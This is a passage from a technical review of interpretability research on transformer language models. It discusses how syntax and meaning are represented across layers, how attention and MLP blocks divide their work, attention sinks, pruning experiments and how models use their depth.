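
| | Example |
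|---|---|
| Original | "We must carefully observe the rules" |
| Syntax twin | "We can barely see the stars" |
| Paraphrase | "The rules must be followed with care" |

The syntax twin has the same sequence of parts of speech as the original but a different meaning. The paraphrase has roughly the same meaning but different syntax.

To represent a whole sentence in a given layer, the researchers either joined the vectors of its last few tokens end to end or averaged them. Joining preserves the word order and averaging discards it. They then tested whether the originals and their partners are arranged in the same way. For example, if the original about rules is closest to an original about laws, is its paraphrase also close to the paraphrase about laws? With N sentence pairs, the measure is:

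similarity = 1 − (r_AB + r_BA)/N

Here r_AB is the rank in set B of each sentence's nearest neighbour in set A, averaged over all sentences, and r_BA is the same measure with the sets swapped. If the two arrangements are unrelated, both average ranks are about N/2 and the similarity is 0. If the nearest neighbours always match, the similarity is almost 1.

For syntax twins, the similarity was above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers joined the token vectors, and above 0.4 when they averaged them. For paraphrases, it was low in the early layers and high from the middle layers on, with a clear drop only in the last layer. Smaller models from the Qwen and Gemma families gave broadly similar results, though in Gemma 3 12B the similarity between paraphrases rose earlier and then dipped.

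The high similarity between syntax twins in the first layers requires little processing, because joining the token vectors preserves word order and a word's embedding already reveals a lot about its part of speech. Tenney and colleagues trained probes on BERT that labelled 89 percent of words correctly from the embeddings alone. The high similarity in later layers is more informative, because it remains after the model has added so much other information.

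Next, Acevedo and colleagues isolated each component. They averaged the vectors of all the other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. Since these sentences mean different things, their meanings should largely cancel out and leave a vector, S, for the shared syntax. For meaning, they averaged the vectors of the sentence's translations into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish to get a vector T. They then removed each component from the original sentence's vector, X, by subtracting the part that points along it:

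X without S = X − ((X · S)/|S|²) S

Removing S greatly reduced the similarity between syntax twins, and removing T greatly reduced the similarity between paraphrases, especially in the middle layers. Removing the average of an unrelated sentence generally had a smaller effect. Removing T left the similarity between syntax twins almost unchanged, so a model can lose much of what identifies a sentence's meaning while keeping its syntax.

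Two further tests showed the same separation. In one, a probe had to name the sequence of parts of speech. In the other, the correct paraphrase had to be among the three sentences closest to the original. These are the results from the best layer for each test:

| Component removed | Correct sequence of parts of speech | Paraphrase among the closest three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Meaning (T) | 85% | 66% |
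| Syntax (S) | 10% | 90% |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85% | 83% |
| Syntax of an unrelated sentence | 81% | 85% |

It is less clear whether meaning depends on syntax. Removing S reduced the similarity between paraphrases in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues attribute to the loss of information such as where each noun stands relative to the verb. But removing S also made the right paraphrase slightly easier to find, as the table shows. The results conflict, perhaps because one measure depends on how all the sentences are arranged and the other only on whether a single pair is close.

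The method also has limits. The sentences had at most ten words, and two sentences can have the same sequence of parts of speech but different structures. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", "with a spoon" describes the eating, whereas in "I liked the twist in the plot", "in the plot" describes the twist. The two averages together account for at most about 40 percent of the squared length of a sentence's vector. The researchers did not intervene while the model was writing, so the results show what its vectors contain but not how it uses them.

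### Shared middle layers and the return to specific words

Acevedo and colleagues built the vector T entirely from translations, with no English text, yet subtracting it from the representations of English sentences made those sentences much harder to match with their paraphrases. The middle layers must therefore represent part of a sentence's meaning in a way that is common to several languages. When the researchers compared the English sentences with their translations, the similarity was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, as it was for paraphrases.

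Programming languages offer a cleaner test because we can check that two programs do the same thing. Yin, Gu and Shen (2026), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, examined Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. They compared functions that solve the same problem in different languages. They also compared each function with a copy in which they replaced the programmer's own names, such as variable names, with random strings, and they checked that every copy still passed its tests.

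In both comparisons, the vectors were most similar, or nearly so, in the middle layers: layers 8 to 15 of 32 in Llama and layers 31 to 43 of 64 in Qwen. Rogue dimensions can inflate cosine similarity, and Li and Subramani found rogue dimensions with very large values in the middle layers of a smaller Qwen2.5 model. But Yin and colleagues also successfully used vectors from these layers, without further training, to detect programs that do the same thing. That would not work if the vectors of all programs were equally similar.

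A model also needs to keep track of which programming language it is writing. Yin and colleagues identified small sets of neurons that matter mainly for one language. After they switched off 315 neurons specific to Go, Llama's success rate on Go problems fell from 34.8 to 4.3 percent, while its success rate in Python hardly changed. The Python neurons were less specific, and switching them off hurt performance in JavaScript almost as much as in Python. When the researchers switched off about 12,000 neurons that are active in all five languages, the model solved no problems, compared with 8 to 21 percent when they switched off the same number of random neurons.

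Yin and colleagues trained a linear probe to identify each token's grammatical role in a program, such as whether it belongs to a loop or a function definition. The probe was most accurate in the earliest layers and least accurate near layer 9 in Llama and layer 36 in Qwen, and its accuracy rose again towards the end. In English, by contrast, syntax twins stayed similar across the layers, and most reviewed studies found syntax easiest to read in the middle layers. One possible reason for the difference is that a code token such as "for" almost determines its own grammatical role, so the probe may have relied on token identity, which tends to fade with depth.

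The recovery near the end makes sense because the model has to produce a particular token, which depends on the language and grammar as well as the meaning of the sentence or program. De Vries and colleagues found that most information about the tasks peaked in layers 5 to 9 of 12 in the Dutch and multilingual BERT models, then declined. They suggest that the last layers lose general information as they convert the vectors back into specific word pieces. The multilingual model peaked earlier, and they speculate that it needs more layers for this conversion because it has to choose among the words of many languages.

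Abstract content is often easiest to read from the middle layers, while the final layers shift towards specific words. This shift starts at different depths in different models. In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between paraphrases drops clearly only in the last layer, whereas in the code models, the similarity between equivalent programs declines gradually through the upper layers.

### Abstract roles in early layers

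Abstract information can also come first. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer with the GPT-2 small architecture to continue a pattern. Each prompt contained a three-token example followed by the first two tokens of a second one. If the prompt is "cat dog cat sun hat", the pattern is ABA and the answer is "sun". If it is "cat dog dog sun hat", the pattern is ABB and the answer is "hat". The tokens were arbitrary, so the model could not use their meanings.

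To solve the task, the model has to work out whether the third token repeats the first or the second. Li and Webb compared pairs of prompts with the same third token but different patterns, such as "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog". They copied attention outputs at the third token from one run into the other. This pushed the answer towards the pattern of the run they copied from. The effect was concentrated in layer 1, where three heads attend from the third token to its earlier copy. These heads produced similar outputs for all prompts with the same pattern, whatever the tokens, so the model had represented an abstract role, A or B, near the start of the network.

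The concrete answer appeared in later layers. Li and Webb trained probes at the last position on prompts with one pattern and tested them on prompts with the other. Because the correct role changes with the pattern, a probe that detects which token plays role A should always get the answer wrong, while a probe that detects the answer should still get it right. In every case, the probes' predictions matched the role in layers 0 to 4 and the answer in layers 7 to 11.

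The early half of this probe result is weaker than it looks, because all the test prompts ended in the same two tokens, in one order or the other. If the last token is "hat", then "sun" must play role A, so a probe could succeed by reading the current token rather than an abstract role. The patching experiment does not have this problem, because the third token was the same in both runs.

A second task gave a similar result. After "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", the model should answer "tall". Patching showed that two heads in the first layer carry information about which pair the final name belongs to, regardless of the name. The heads that retrieve the attribute are mostly in layers 2 to 6.

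These are small models with artificial tasks, and their last layers prepare a specific token, as those of larger models do. But they show that the architecture does not restrict abstract information to the later layers. A single attention step can compare two tokens and establish that they match. The meaning of a sentence may appear later because it takes more steps to compute, not because it is more abstract.

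### Which block adds the meaning?

For natural language, the evidence suggests that layers add information more than they replace it. Syntactic information mostly persists across the layers, and information about meaning is added after the early layers, though the identity of individual words fades. This fits the architecture, in which information stays in the residual stream by default.

These studies provide much less evidence about whether attention or MLPs add the meaning. Yin and colleagues set out to examine the MLPs, but their similarity measurements and syntax probes used the output vectors of whole layers. Acevedo and colleagues also worked with whole layers. Their results would look the same whether attention built the shared meaning by combining words, MLPs built it from the merged vectors, or both built it together.

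Li and Subramani come closest to separating the contributions of attention and MLP blocks. They compared probes trained on attention outputs with probes trained on the residual stream. In the middle layers, the probes identified the lexeme in about 20 to 40 percent of cases from attention outputs and 60 to 90 percent from the stream. Inflection was easy to read from both, though somewhat easier from the stream. These results fit the idea that attention mainly brings in information about other words. But the stream also contains the word's own embedding and every earlier update, so the MLPs' contribution cannot be inferred from the difference. Lexeme and inflection also do not cover the meaning of a sentence.

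The answer is clearer for the pattern task, a narrow case in which patching traced the abstract role to three attention heads. But Li and Webb also trained a network with no attention, which received the whole prompt as one long vector. It learned the task, and adding the average difference between the two patterns switched its answer every time, just as in the transformer. A nonlinear network can therefore compute the same roles without attention if it receives all the tokens at once, but in a transformer only attention can combine information from different tokens.

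To test directly which block makes paraphrased sentences more alike, researchers could repeat the paraphrase comparison within each layer, once after attention and once after the MLP, and see where similarity rises most. To find out whether the model uses that block's update, they would also have to copy it from one sentence into another and check whether the model continues the text according to the first sentence's meaning.

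## When gathering context gives way to refining the prediction

In the "New York" example, attention first brings in the previous word, and the MLP then works on the combination. Several research groups think the whole network follows a similar order, with earlier layers mostly gathering context from other positions and later layers mostly refining a prediction from it. The addition study fits this view, since Llama 3 8B could finish a sum without using attention in roughly the second half of its layers. But the groups place the main changes at very different depths, from 20 to 85 percent of the way through the network.

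### Deleting and swapping layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) ran four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers each, after deleting one layer or swapping two neighbouring layers. Deleting a layer leaves the residual stream unchanged at that point.

Most of these changes did surprisingly little harm. Without retraining, the altered models generally kept 72 to 95 percent of their original prediction accuracy. But deleting or moving the first layer ruined the predictions, and so did swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

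Swapping two middle layers did less damage than deleting one. If neither layer uses the other's output, their order should not matter, because their updates are summed. Neighbouring middle layers therefore seem to work partly independently of each other.

Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
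| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | The model fails without the first layer, and early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features from the context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns features into candidates for the next token | Neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
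| Residual sharpening | Removes features and adjusts confidence | Neurons that suppress particular tokens outnumber those that promote them |

Multiplying each neuron's write vector by the unembedding matrix identified the neurons in the last two rows. A "prediction neuron" strongly raises the logits of a few tokens and hardly affects the rest, while a "suppression neuron" strongly lowers the logits of a few. Prediction neurons appeared around the midpoint of the models and peaked at about 85 percent of depth. Suppression neurons were most common in the final layers.

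Lad and colleagues also divided the length of the attention output by the length of the MLP output in each layer. The ratio was highest in the first few layers and then declined, so the MLPs contributed a growing share of each layer's output. In GPT-2, the ratio rose again in the final layer. They suspect this is because GPT-2 uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding.

Deleting and swapping layers can, alone, only separate the ends of the network from the middle. The boundary between the second and third stages comes from neuron counts and the logit lens, which detect information only once it is in the form of an output token. The first boundary is also uncertain, because some models with learned position encodings still join word pieces well after their first few layers. Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and say that several stages can occur at once.

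### Which layers later positions depend on

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for a similar change in the 80 layers of Llama 3.1 70B, mostly using ten word problems from the GSM8K maths benchmark. They first divided the length of each update by the length of the stream it was added to. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the layers, dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention, and rose again in the last few layers.

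The updates changed direction at about the same depth, tending to point against the residual stream before the midpoint and along it afterward. Csordás and colleagues interpret this as a shift from erasing features to strengthening them, but the earlier cosine similarity examples showed that an update's direction doesn't reliably indicate which of these it is doing.

Their stronger evidence comes from skipping one layer at a time and measuring how much the updates of all later layers changed. In a second version, they skipped the layer only at positions up to a chosen point and measured the changes only at positions after it. This isolates the information that later positions receive through attention.

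Except for a few layers near the top, skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later positions. If the same holds for the Colosseum prompt, skipping layer 60 at the last piece of "Colosseum" would hardly change what the model computes at "of". But when the researchers skipped layers at every position, skipping late layers changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping early ones. The late layers are therefore needed for the prediction at the current position, even though they have little effect on later positions.

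Some decline with depth is inevitable, because attention can carry a layer's update to other positions only in later layers. In an 80-layer model, an update from layer 60 can reach other positions only in layers 61 to 80, and an update from the last layer cannot reach them at all. But this does not explain a sharp drop at the midpoint, where 40 layers of attention remain.

The late layers also depended little on one another. Skipping one changed the updates of the layers after it much less than skipping an early layer did. From about the same depth, the logit lens predictions began to match the model's final prediction, which fits the idea that these layers make separate adjustments to the probabilities.

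Llama 3.1 8B and 405B also showed this pattern, and two Qwen 3 models showed a weaker version. In Qwen 3 32B, by contrast, the early layers built little on what earlier positions had computed, and the model began to combine information across positions only around layer 40 of 64. One layer seemed to collect most of the information from the preceding text.

### Attention sinks and one very long vector

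*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) gives a third account, which depends on what happens at the start token. It proposes that models mix information across positions in the first 20 percent of their layers, compress it in the next 65 percent, and refine the prediction in the last 15 percent.

In many models, the vector at the start token suddenly becomes 1,000 to 10,000 times longer, usually within the first six layers. A few very large entries, called massive activations, account for most of this length. Because this vector is the same in every text, the jump always occurs at the same layer of a given model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M.

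Attention sinks form at about the same depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as a sink if it gives the start token an average weight of at least 0.3. Once the vector has grown, most heads in several models qualify. One likely reason is that a vector with a few dominant entries still points in a distinctive direction after normalisation. A head can learn to give that direction a high score, and so stay inactive when no other token is relevant.

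The "compression" is a drop in entropy, H. This is the logarithm of the effective rank described earlier, except that the researchers do not subtract the average vector first. Let σ₁, σ₂ and so on be the singular values, from largest to smallest, of the matrix with one row per position. The j-th direction's share of the total squared length is p_j = σ_j² / Σ_k σ_k². H is close to zero if one direction accounts for nearly all of that total.

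They prove that one very long vector forces H to be low. Let M be the squared length of the start token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, measure how closely the others align with the start token's direction. Then:

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value is the most squared length that all the rows together can contribute along any single direction. Along the start token's direction, the start token contributes M and the others contribute αR, so the largest squared singular value is at least M + αR. The squared lengths of all the rows total M + R, so the first direction's share, p₁, is at least (M + αR)/(M + R).

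Suppose a text has 1,000 positions whose vectors are all perpendicular and equally long. The entropy is about 10 bits. If the first vector becomes 1,000 times as long as the others, M is 1,000,000, R is 999 and α is 0. The first direction now accounts for 99.9 percent of the total squared length, and the entropy falls to about 0.02 bits.

The example also shows why "compression" can be a misleading name. The other 999 vectors have not changed and are still as different from one another as they could be, so low entropy by this measure does not show that the model has compressed the information in the text. Eliasof's study provides better evidence of compression, because its bottleneck mostly remained when all the vectors had equal length.

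Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed that the long vector causes both effects by removing the first layer's MLP update at the start token in LLaMA3 8B and leaving everything else in place. The vector stayed at most twice as long as the others, instead of becoming at least 100 times as long. Entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02, and the share of heads acting as sinks fell from 85–100 percent to zero. An MLP update at one position can therefore change where heads attend throughout the network.

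The mechanism varies between models. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up the long vector in several steps, so removing one step only partly restores the entropy. Gemma 7B starts with long vectors at every position and shortens all but the first. In some models, attention sinks persisted after the entropy had recovered.

In the last 15 percent of layers, the vectors at ordinary positions grow closer in length to the start token's vector. Many heads then attend from each position to itself or the previous one, which Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret as selective refinement.

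Some mixing between positions continues in the middle phase, although they describe it as stopping. A head that gives the start token a weight of 0.3 still distributes the remaining 0.7 among other positions. The studies of factual recall found that blocking attention to a name did the most harm in the middle and upper layers, well inside this phase. Sinks show that many heads are often inactive, but they don't show that the model has finished gathering context.

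### Gated attention without the compressed middle

If prediction required compression, a model that skipped compression should perform worse. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compares several designs with about 450 million parameters, including a standard transformer and one with gated attention. The gate multiplies each entry of the heads' combined output by a number between 0 and 1 that the model computes from the vector at the current position. This lets a head write almost nothing without attending to the start token.

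The standard model followed the sequence of mixing, compression and refinement. The gated model had no clear compression phase, and its average attention weight on the first token was 0.0091, compared with 0.2580 in the standard model. Its predictions were slightly better, with a perplexity of 14.64 against 14.79. (Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.)

Su suggests that the gates filter out irrelevant context at every layer, so the model doesn't need a separate phase for it. The comparison covers small models trained on 10 billion tokens, and Su measured compression by counting the directions needed to explain 99 percent of the variance, not by entropy. Still, it shows that at this scale a model can predict at least as well without strong sinks or a compressed middle. The middle phase may therefore be a side effect of how standard attention lets a head stay inactive.

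### Early guesses at the next token

Another way to follow the change is to look at what each layer would predict if it were the last. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, did this by applying the tuned lens to four models continuing passages from Wikipedia. In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75 percent of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third in the last layer. Later layers changed almost 80 percent of the first-layer predictions that were among those ten tokens, and nearly all of those from outside the top 1,000.

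Gupta and colleagues call this "guess, then refine". Early layers have little context, so the best guess is a common word such as "the". To check that the lens itself was not causing this, they trained new lenses that gave the most common token a thousandth of its usual influence on training, and that token still dominated the early guesses.

The tuned lens only forecasts the model's final prediction, so when it decodes early vectors into common tokens such as "the", those tokens aren't necessarily guesses the model makes. If a vector contained no useful information, the best forecast would be the average of all final predictions, with common tokens at the top. The results are good evidence that early vectors contain little information about the next token, but they don't imply that later layers read "the" and then reject it.

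A patching experiment that doesn't use the lens gives clearer evidence of two phases. Gupta and colleagues gave the model a multiple-choice question with the options A to D. At the position where it would answer, they inserted the vector from a prompt that asked whether a text was positive or negative. When they did this in early layers, the model still answered with a letter, so it must have gathered the right set of options afterwards. When they did it in later layers, the model answered "positive" or "negative", so the remaining layers did not replace the inserted information with information from the actual question.

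### Removing attention from late layers

If late layers no longer gather much context, they should still work without attention. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested this in several ways on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. From a chosen layer onwards, they either altered the vectors at all positions before the current one or skipped the attention blocks.

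One test froze the vectors at earlier positions, so that all later layers read the same vectors there. When the models had to name a country's capital, freezing them in the top half of the layers did almost no harm. The models therefore didn't need to process the question further in those layers, although the final position could still read it. Replacing the earlier vectors with noise was harmless only in about the top 30 percent of layers.

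They also replaced the vector for "Italy" with the one for "France" from another prompt. Up to about two thirds of the way through the models, this changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Later replacements had no effect, so the final position had already received the information needed for the answer.

Other tasks depended on attention in later layers. On SQuAD, where the model has to copy an answer from a passage, Mistral 7B matched its normal performance only if freezing began after layer 30 of 32. In single-digit arithmetic, skipping attention reduced Llemma 7B to chance wherever the skipping began, which conflicts with the addition study. The two studies used different models, and Llemma was far less accurate even without skipping, so late attention may matter more when a model solves a task less reliably.

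Research on making models smaller provides similar evidence. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) reports earlier results in which removing eight attention blocks lowered Mistral's average accuracy only from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLPs lowered it to 0.534. For a Llama model, removing the attention blocks lowered accuracy from 0.682 to 0.681, and removing the MLPs lowered it to 0.619. In the paper's own measurements, the later attention blocks of Mistral and Llama changed their inputs least, while in Qwen only the first attention block stood out as important.

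Even the last layer, which is important as a whole, depends mainly on its MLP. *ShortGPT* (2024) measured the perplexity of Llama 2 7B on 100 book passages:

| Removed from the last layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.60 |
| Attention | 7.65 |
| MLP | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

*ShortGPT* suggests that the final MLP works as part of the readout. This fits a finding in *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) that deeper layers of Llama 2 change the stream less, except for the last, which changes the stream's direction more than any other layer.

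Late attention is not entirely redundant, though. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that the perplexity of 40-layer Llama 2 13B was 5.06 with four late attention blocks removed, 5.76 with 13 removed and 60.31 with 25 removed. When the method chose 16 blocks to remove, it removed most of the blocks from layer 23 upwards but kept those in layers 37 and 40. Removing the deepest 16 instead gave worse results, so some of the last blocks are still useful.

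Attention sinks may explain part of the redundancy. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sink heads as "dumping grounds" for surplus attention weight, and removing an inactive head changes little. That would explain why a block can be unnecessary on most texts but still matter on the few where its heads become active.

Models can also be trained without late attention from the start. *ShishuLM* (2025) trained models whose top layers contained only MLPs, and they performed about as well as standard transformers with the same number of parameters. Because the parameters saved on attention were used for additional MLPs, the result supports moving capacity from late attention to MLPs rather than only removing late attention.

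Which layers are redundant also depends on normalisation. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) trained two 80-layer models on the same 250 billion tokens, one with the usual normalisation before each block and one with a design closer to the original 2017 transformer. In the second model, deleting a layer did more damage the deeper it was, apart from the first few layers, which were essential. Deep transformers therefore don't always have weak late layers.

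In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers* (December 2026), Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa compared attention and MLP blocks in Pythia 410M. They switched off either all attention updates or all MLP updates from a chosen layer to the end, and recorded where the model's original top token then ranked. When they switched off the MLPs from an early layer, the token's rank dropped by several orders of magnitude, for example from first to somewhere in the thousands. Switching off attention caused a much smaller drop. Both effects shrank when they started from later layers.

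This result needs more caution than the pruning results. Nishikawa and colleagues show two prompts and mostly judge the curves by eye, without a fixed threshold for when a prediction counts as stable. One prompt ends in "use this technique when", and the word "when" suggests what might follow, so the prediction may need little distant context. In Pythia 410M, the MLPs create the long vector at the first token, so switching them off early also disrupts attention sinks. Some of the damage may come from heads that can no longer stay inactive.

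### Where the boundaries fall

Relative depth is a reasonable scale for comparing these studies. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the vectors of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the best matches were between layers at about the same relative depth. They tested only one pair of models, but the result suggests that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers.

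| Study | What changes | Approximate relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Sinks have formed and broad mixing ends | 20% |
| Lad and colleagues | Prediction neurons become common | 50% |
| Csordás and colleagues | Skipped layers stop affecting later positions | 50% |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Freezing earlier positions becomes harmless (capitals) | 50% |
| Ben-Artzy and Schwartz | Replacing the country stops changing the answer | 67% |
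| Su | Refinement begins in the standard model | 67% |
| Lad and colleagues | Prediction neurons peak | 85% |
| Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues | Vector lengths become more equal | 85% |

Many of these boundaries are compatible because they mark different events. A position can stop producing information that other positions need before the final position has finished reading it. This explains why Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found one boundary at 50 percent and another at 67 percent in the same task. Freezing the vector for "Italy" leaves its information readable, whereas replacing the vector removes that information.

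The boundaries at 20 and 85 percent are based on the start token's vector and the accompanying attention patterns, so they need not coincide with changes in the prediction. For example, when Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues read out answers to multiple-choice questions from intermediate layers, accuracy was mostly flat until 40 to 60 percent of depth and then rose sharply. They do not count this rise as a boundary because the massive activations don't change there, but it matches the midpoint that Lad and Csordás found.

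Su also uses the three phases of Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues but places the start of refinement much earlier, because Su defines it by a dip in the similarity between positions. By that measure, refinement takes up a third of the layers in the standard model and about two thirds in some designs that reuse early attention inputs. Where refinement starts therefore depends on the architecture as well as the measure.

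The change around the network's midpoint has the best support, since several methods agree on it and two of them use interventions. What changes is how much later positions depend on the computation at earlier ones. Attention does not stop there, and the final position may keep attending to earlier ones for many more layers, depending on the task.

### Do harder problems use more depth?

Gupta and colleagues argue that models use more layers for harder predictions. They recorded the earliest layer at which the tuned lens ranked the model's final prediction first. This was around layer 5 of 32 for words such as "the" and "a" in both Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives.

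Part of this difference may come from the early guesses. If the lens usually ranks common words first in the first few layers, it will often be right when the answer is "the", even if those layers have done nothing to identify the answer. Gupta and colleagues also recorded when the chosen token reached the top for the last time and found a similar order, but this measure can still count lucky guesses because a lucky guess can stay at the top through all the remaining layers.

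Their results for facts are harder to explain in this way. When Pythia 6.9B gave a correct answer of three tokens, such as "New York City", the first token became the lens's top prediction around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is easy to predict after "New York", so it can become the top prediction much earlier.

Csordás and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion with a different measure. If e_l is the average effect of skipping layer l on later layers at future positions, their depth score is:

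d = Σ_l l · e_l / Σ_l e_l

Suppose the layers of a four-layer model have effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The score is the average layer number weighted by effect, (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. If harder problems relied more on later layers, their score would be higher. The researchers tested this on MATH benchmark problems of different difficulty levels and on questions that require different numbers of reasoning steps, using 20 examples for each level. The score did not rise with difficulty in either case.

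They also erased the information at individual tokens, one layer at a time. If a model worked through a multi-step calculation in order, it should need the numbers for the last step until a later layer than those for earlier steps. But in the Llama models, all the numbers stopped mattering at about the same depth, near the middle.

These findings can both be true because Gupta and colleagues measure when the answer becomes readable, while Csordás and colleagues measure which layers produce information that later positions use. Neither study measures how much computation a problem receives, since a standard transformer runs every layer for every token. After an easy word becomes readable, the remaining layers can still refine its probability. The answer to a hard problem can become readable late even if the model hasn't solved the problem's parts one after another.

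Deeper models tend to perform better. Across 132 open models, Csordás and colleagues found that the number of layers predicted benchmark scores even after they accounted for width. They attribute this to the smaller, more precise adjustments that extra layers allow. Models can also handle a long problem by writing out intermediate steps, which gives them another full pass through the network for each token they write.

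The fixed depth may come from training rather than the architecture. Small transformers that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic did use later layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers, and not the questions, which are unpredictable. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic made little difference, so it may be hard to change how a trained model spreads its work across layers.

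## What happens when either part is removed, frozen or replaced

The usual summary, that attention moves information and the MLP processes it, combines three claims. The first, that only attention moves information between positions, is true of a standard transformer by design. The second, that MLPs hold most of the associations a model learns in training, tends to be true. The third and strictest, that each part can do only its own job, is false.

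The best evidence comes from models that researchers built or trained differently, because switching off a block in an already trained model shows only what that model relies on. A model that never had the block may learn to do the same work in another way.

### Common associations and the context

After "John gave a book to", the word "the" is a reasonable guess in almost any text. If the text has mentioned Mary, "Mary" may be a better guess, but the model has to find the name in the context. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (Chen, Bruna and Bietti, 2024) uses a small task designed to separate these two kinds of prediction.

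Each text in the task is a sequence of 256 characters that ends in a "trigger" character. Each trigger is followed, with equal probability, by either a noise character, which is the same in every text, or a target character, which differs from text to text. The model can learn the noise character as a fixed association, like "the" after "to", but it has to look up the target after an earlier trigger, as an induction head does.

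A two-layer transformer learned to predict the noise character after a trigger about half the time, matching its training data. When Chen and colleagues removed its second MLP, the model gave the target a probability of about 0.98. The second attention layer attended to targets that followed earlier triggers and ignored the noise characters. In this model, the MLP had stored the fixed association between the trigger and the noise character, and attention looked up the target.

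To explain this division, Chen and colleagues calculated the first training step of a simplified one-layer model whose weights start at zero. Let α be the probability of noise, N the number of other characters and η the learning rate, which they allow to differ between blocks. The step increases the noise character's lead over all others by about:

MLP: η · α

Attention: η · α/N

The MLP takes as input the vector at the last position, which always holds the trigger, so every training text gives it the same clear signal. Attention starts with equal weights on all positions, so it receives an average of the whole text, in which any one character has only a small share. With 65 characters and equal learning rates, attention's signal is 65 times weaker than the MLP's. The number of texts needed for attention's signal to stand out from random variation between texts is roughly proportional to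 N, while the number needed for the MLP hardly depends on N.

The MLP therefore learns the association first. Chen and colleagues show that the next training step turns attention towards positions that follow a trigger, and slightly more towards targets than towards noise. The calculations cover only the start of training in a very simple model, but the two-layer transformer also learned the noise character first and the lookup later.

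In a model without MLPs, attention also learned the noise association, storing it in components of its value matrices that were separable from the rest. Since attention can store this association, the MLP's role in this task depends on learning it faster.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Pythia 1B. They kept its MLPs but simplified some of the weight matrices with LASER, which keeps only a matrix's strongest components. For the prompt "Madrid is located in", this lowered the probability of "the" from 0.499 to 0.027 and raised that of "Spain" from 0.079 to 0.300. They also tested 100 sentences like "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to". After 14,000 training steps, the right name was 2.3 times as probable as "the", and LASER raised this ratio to 12.3.

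The discarded components evidently favoured common words. Chen and colleagues count predicting "Spain" as reasoning from context because the model has to combine "Madrid" with "located in". But "Spain" is not in the prompt, and the studies of factual recall found that early MLPs help supply such facts. The result shows that parts of some MLPs promote "the", but not that attention supplies facts without help from MLPs. "The" was also a valid continuation, since the unaltered model continued with "the north of Spain".

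Simplifying the MLPs can also reduce accuracy. On the GSM8K maths benchmark, it lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.0 to 53.8 percent when the prompt contained the standard eight worked examples. It raised the accuracy of Phi-3 from 56.0 to 66.1 percent when the prompt contained one.

### Attention frozen at random values

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained small Llama-style models in which some parts kept their random starting values. They compared three versions with a standard transformer:

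- Frozen-QK has random query and key matrices. Its attention weights still depend on the text, because the vectors that these matrices multiply do.
- MixiT has random attention weights that are the same for every text. One position always draws on another by the same amount, whatever the words are.
- Frozen-MLP has random MLPs but trains its attention normally.

| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
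|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value among up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Chain several lookups | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Add two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Check whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Judge whether a review is positive | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

MixiT fails at lookups because the position of the right item changes from text to text. In "adcada", for example, the final "a" leads to the "d" that followed the previous "a", and that "d" leads to the "c" that followed the previous "d". A model with fixed attention weights cannot reliably follow such a chain when its position varies.

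The other tasks need less flexibility. When both numbers have ten digits, matching digits are always the same distance apart, so fixed attention weights can bring them together for the MLPs to add. For reviews, a rough mixture of all the words seems to be enough.

Frozen-QK could do the lookups because it still formed a previous-token head and an induction head. Training must have adjusted the rest of the model until the random query and key matrices produced useful matches. Dong and colleagues also prove that a single Frozen-QK layer with an MLP can approximate any continuous function of the current and earlier positions over a bounded range of inputs. Attention weights therefore have to depend on the text for some tasks, but the query and key matrices do not have to be trained.

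Both changes made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. On educational web pages, perplexity was about 21 for the standard model, 24 for Frozen-QK and 59 for MixiT.

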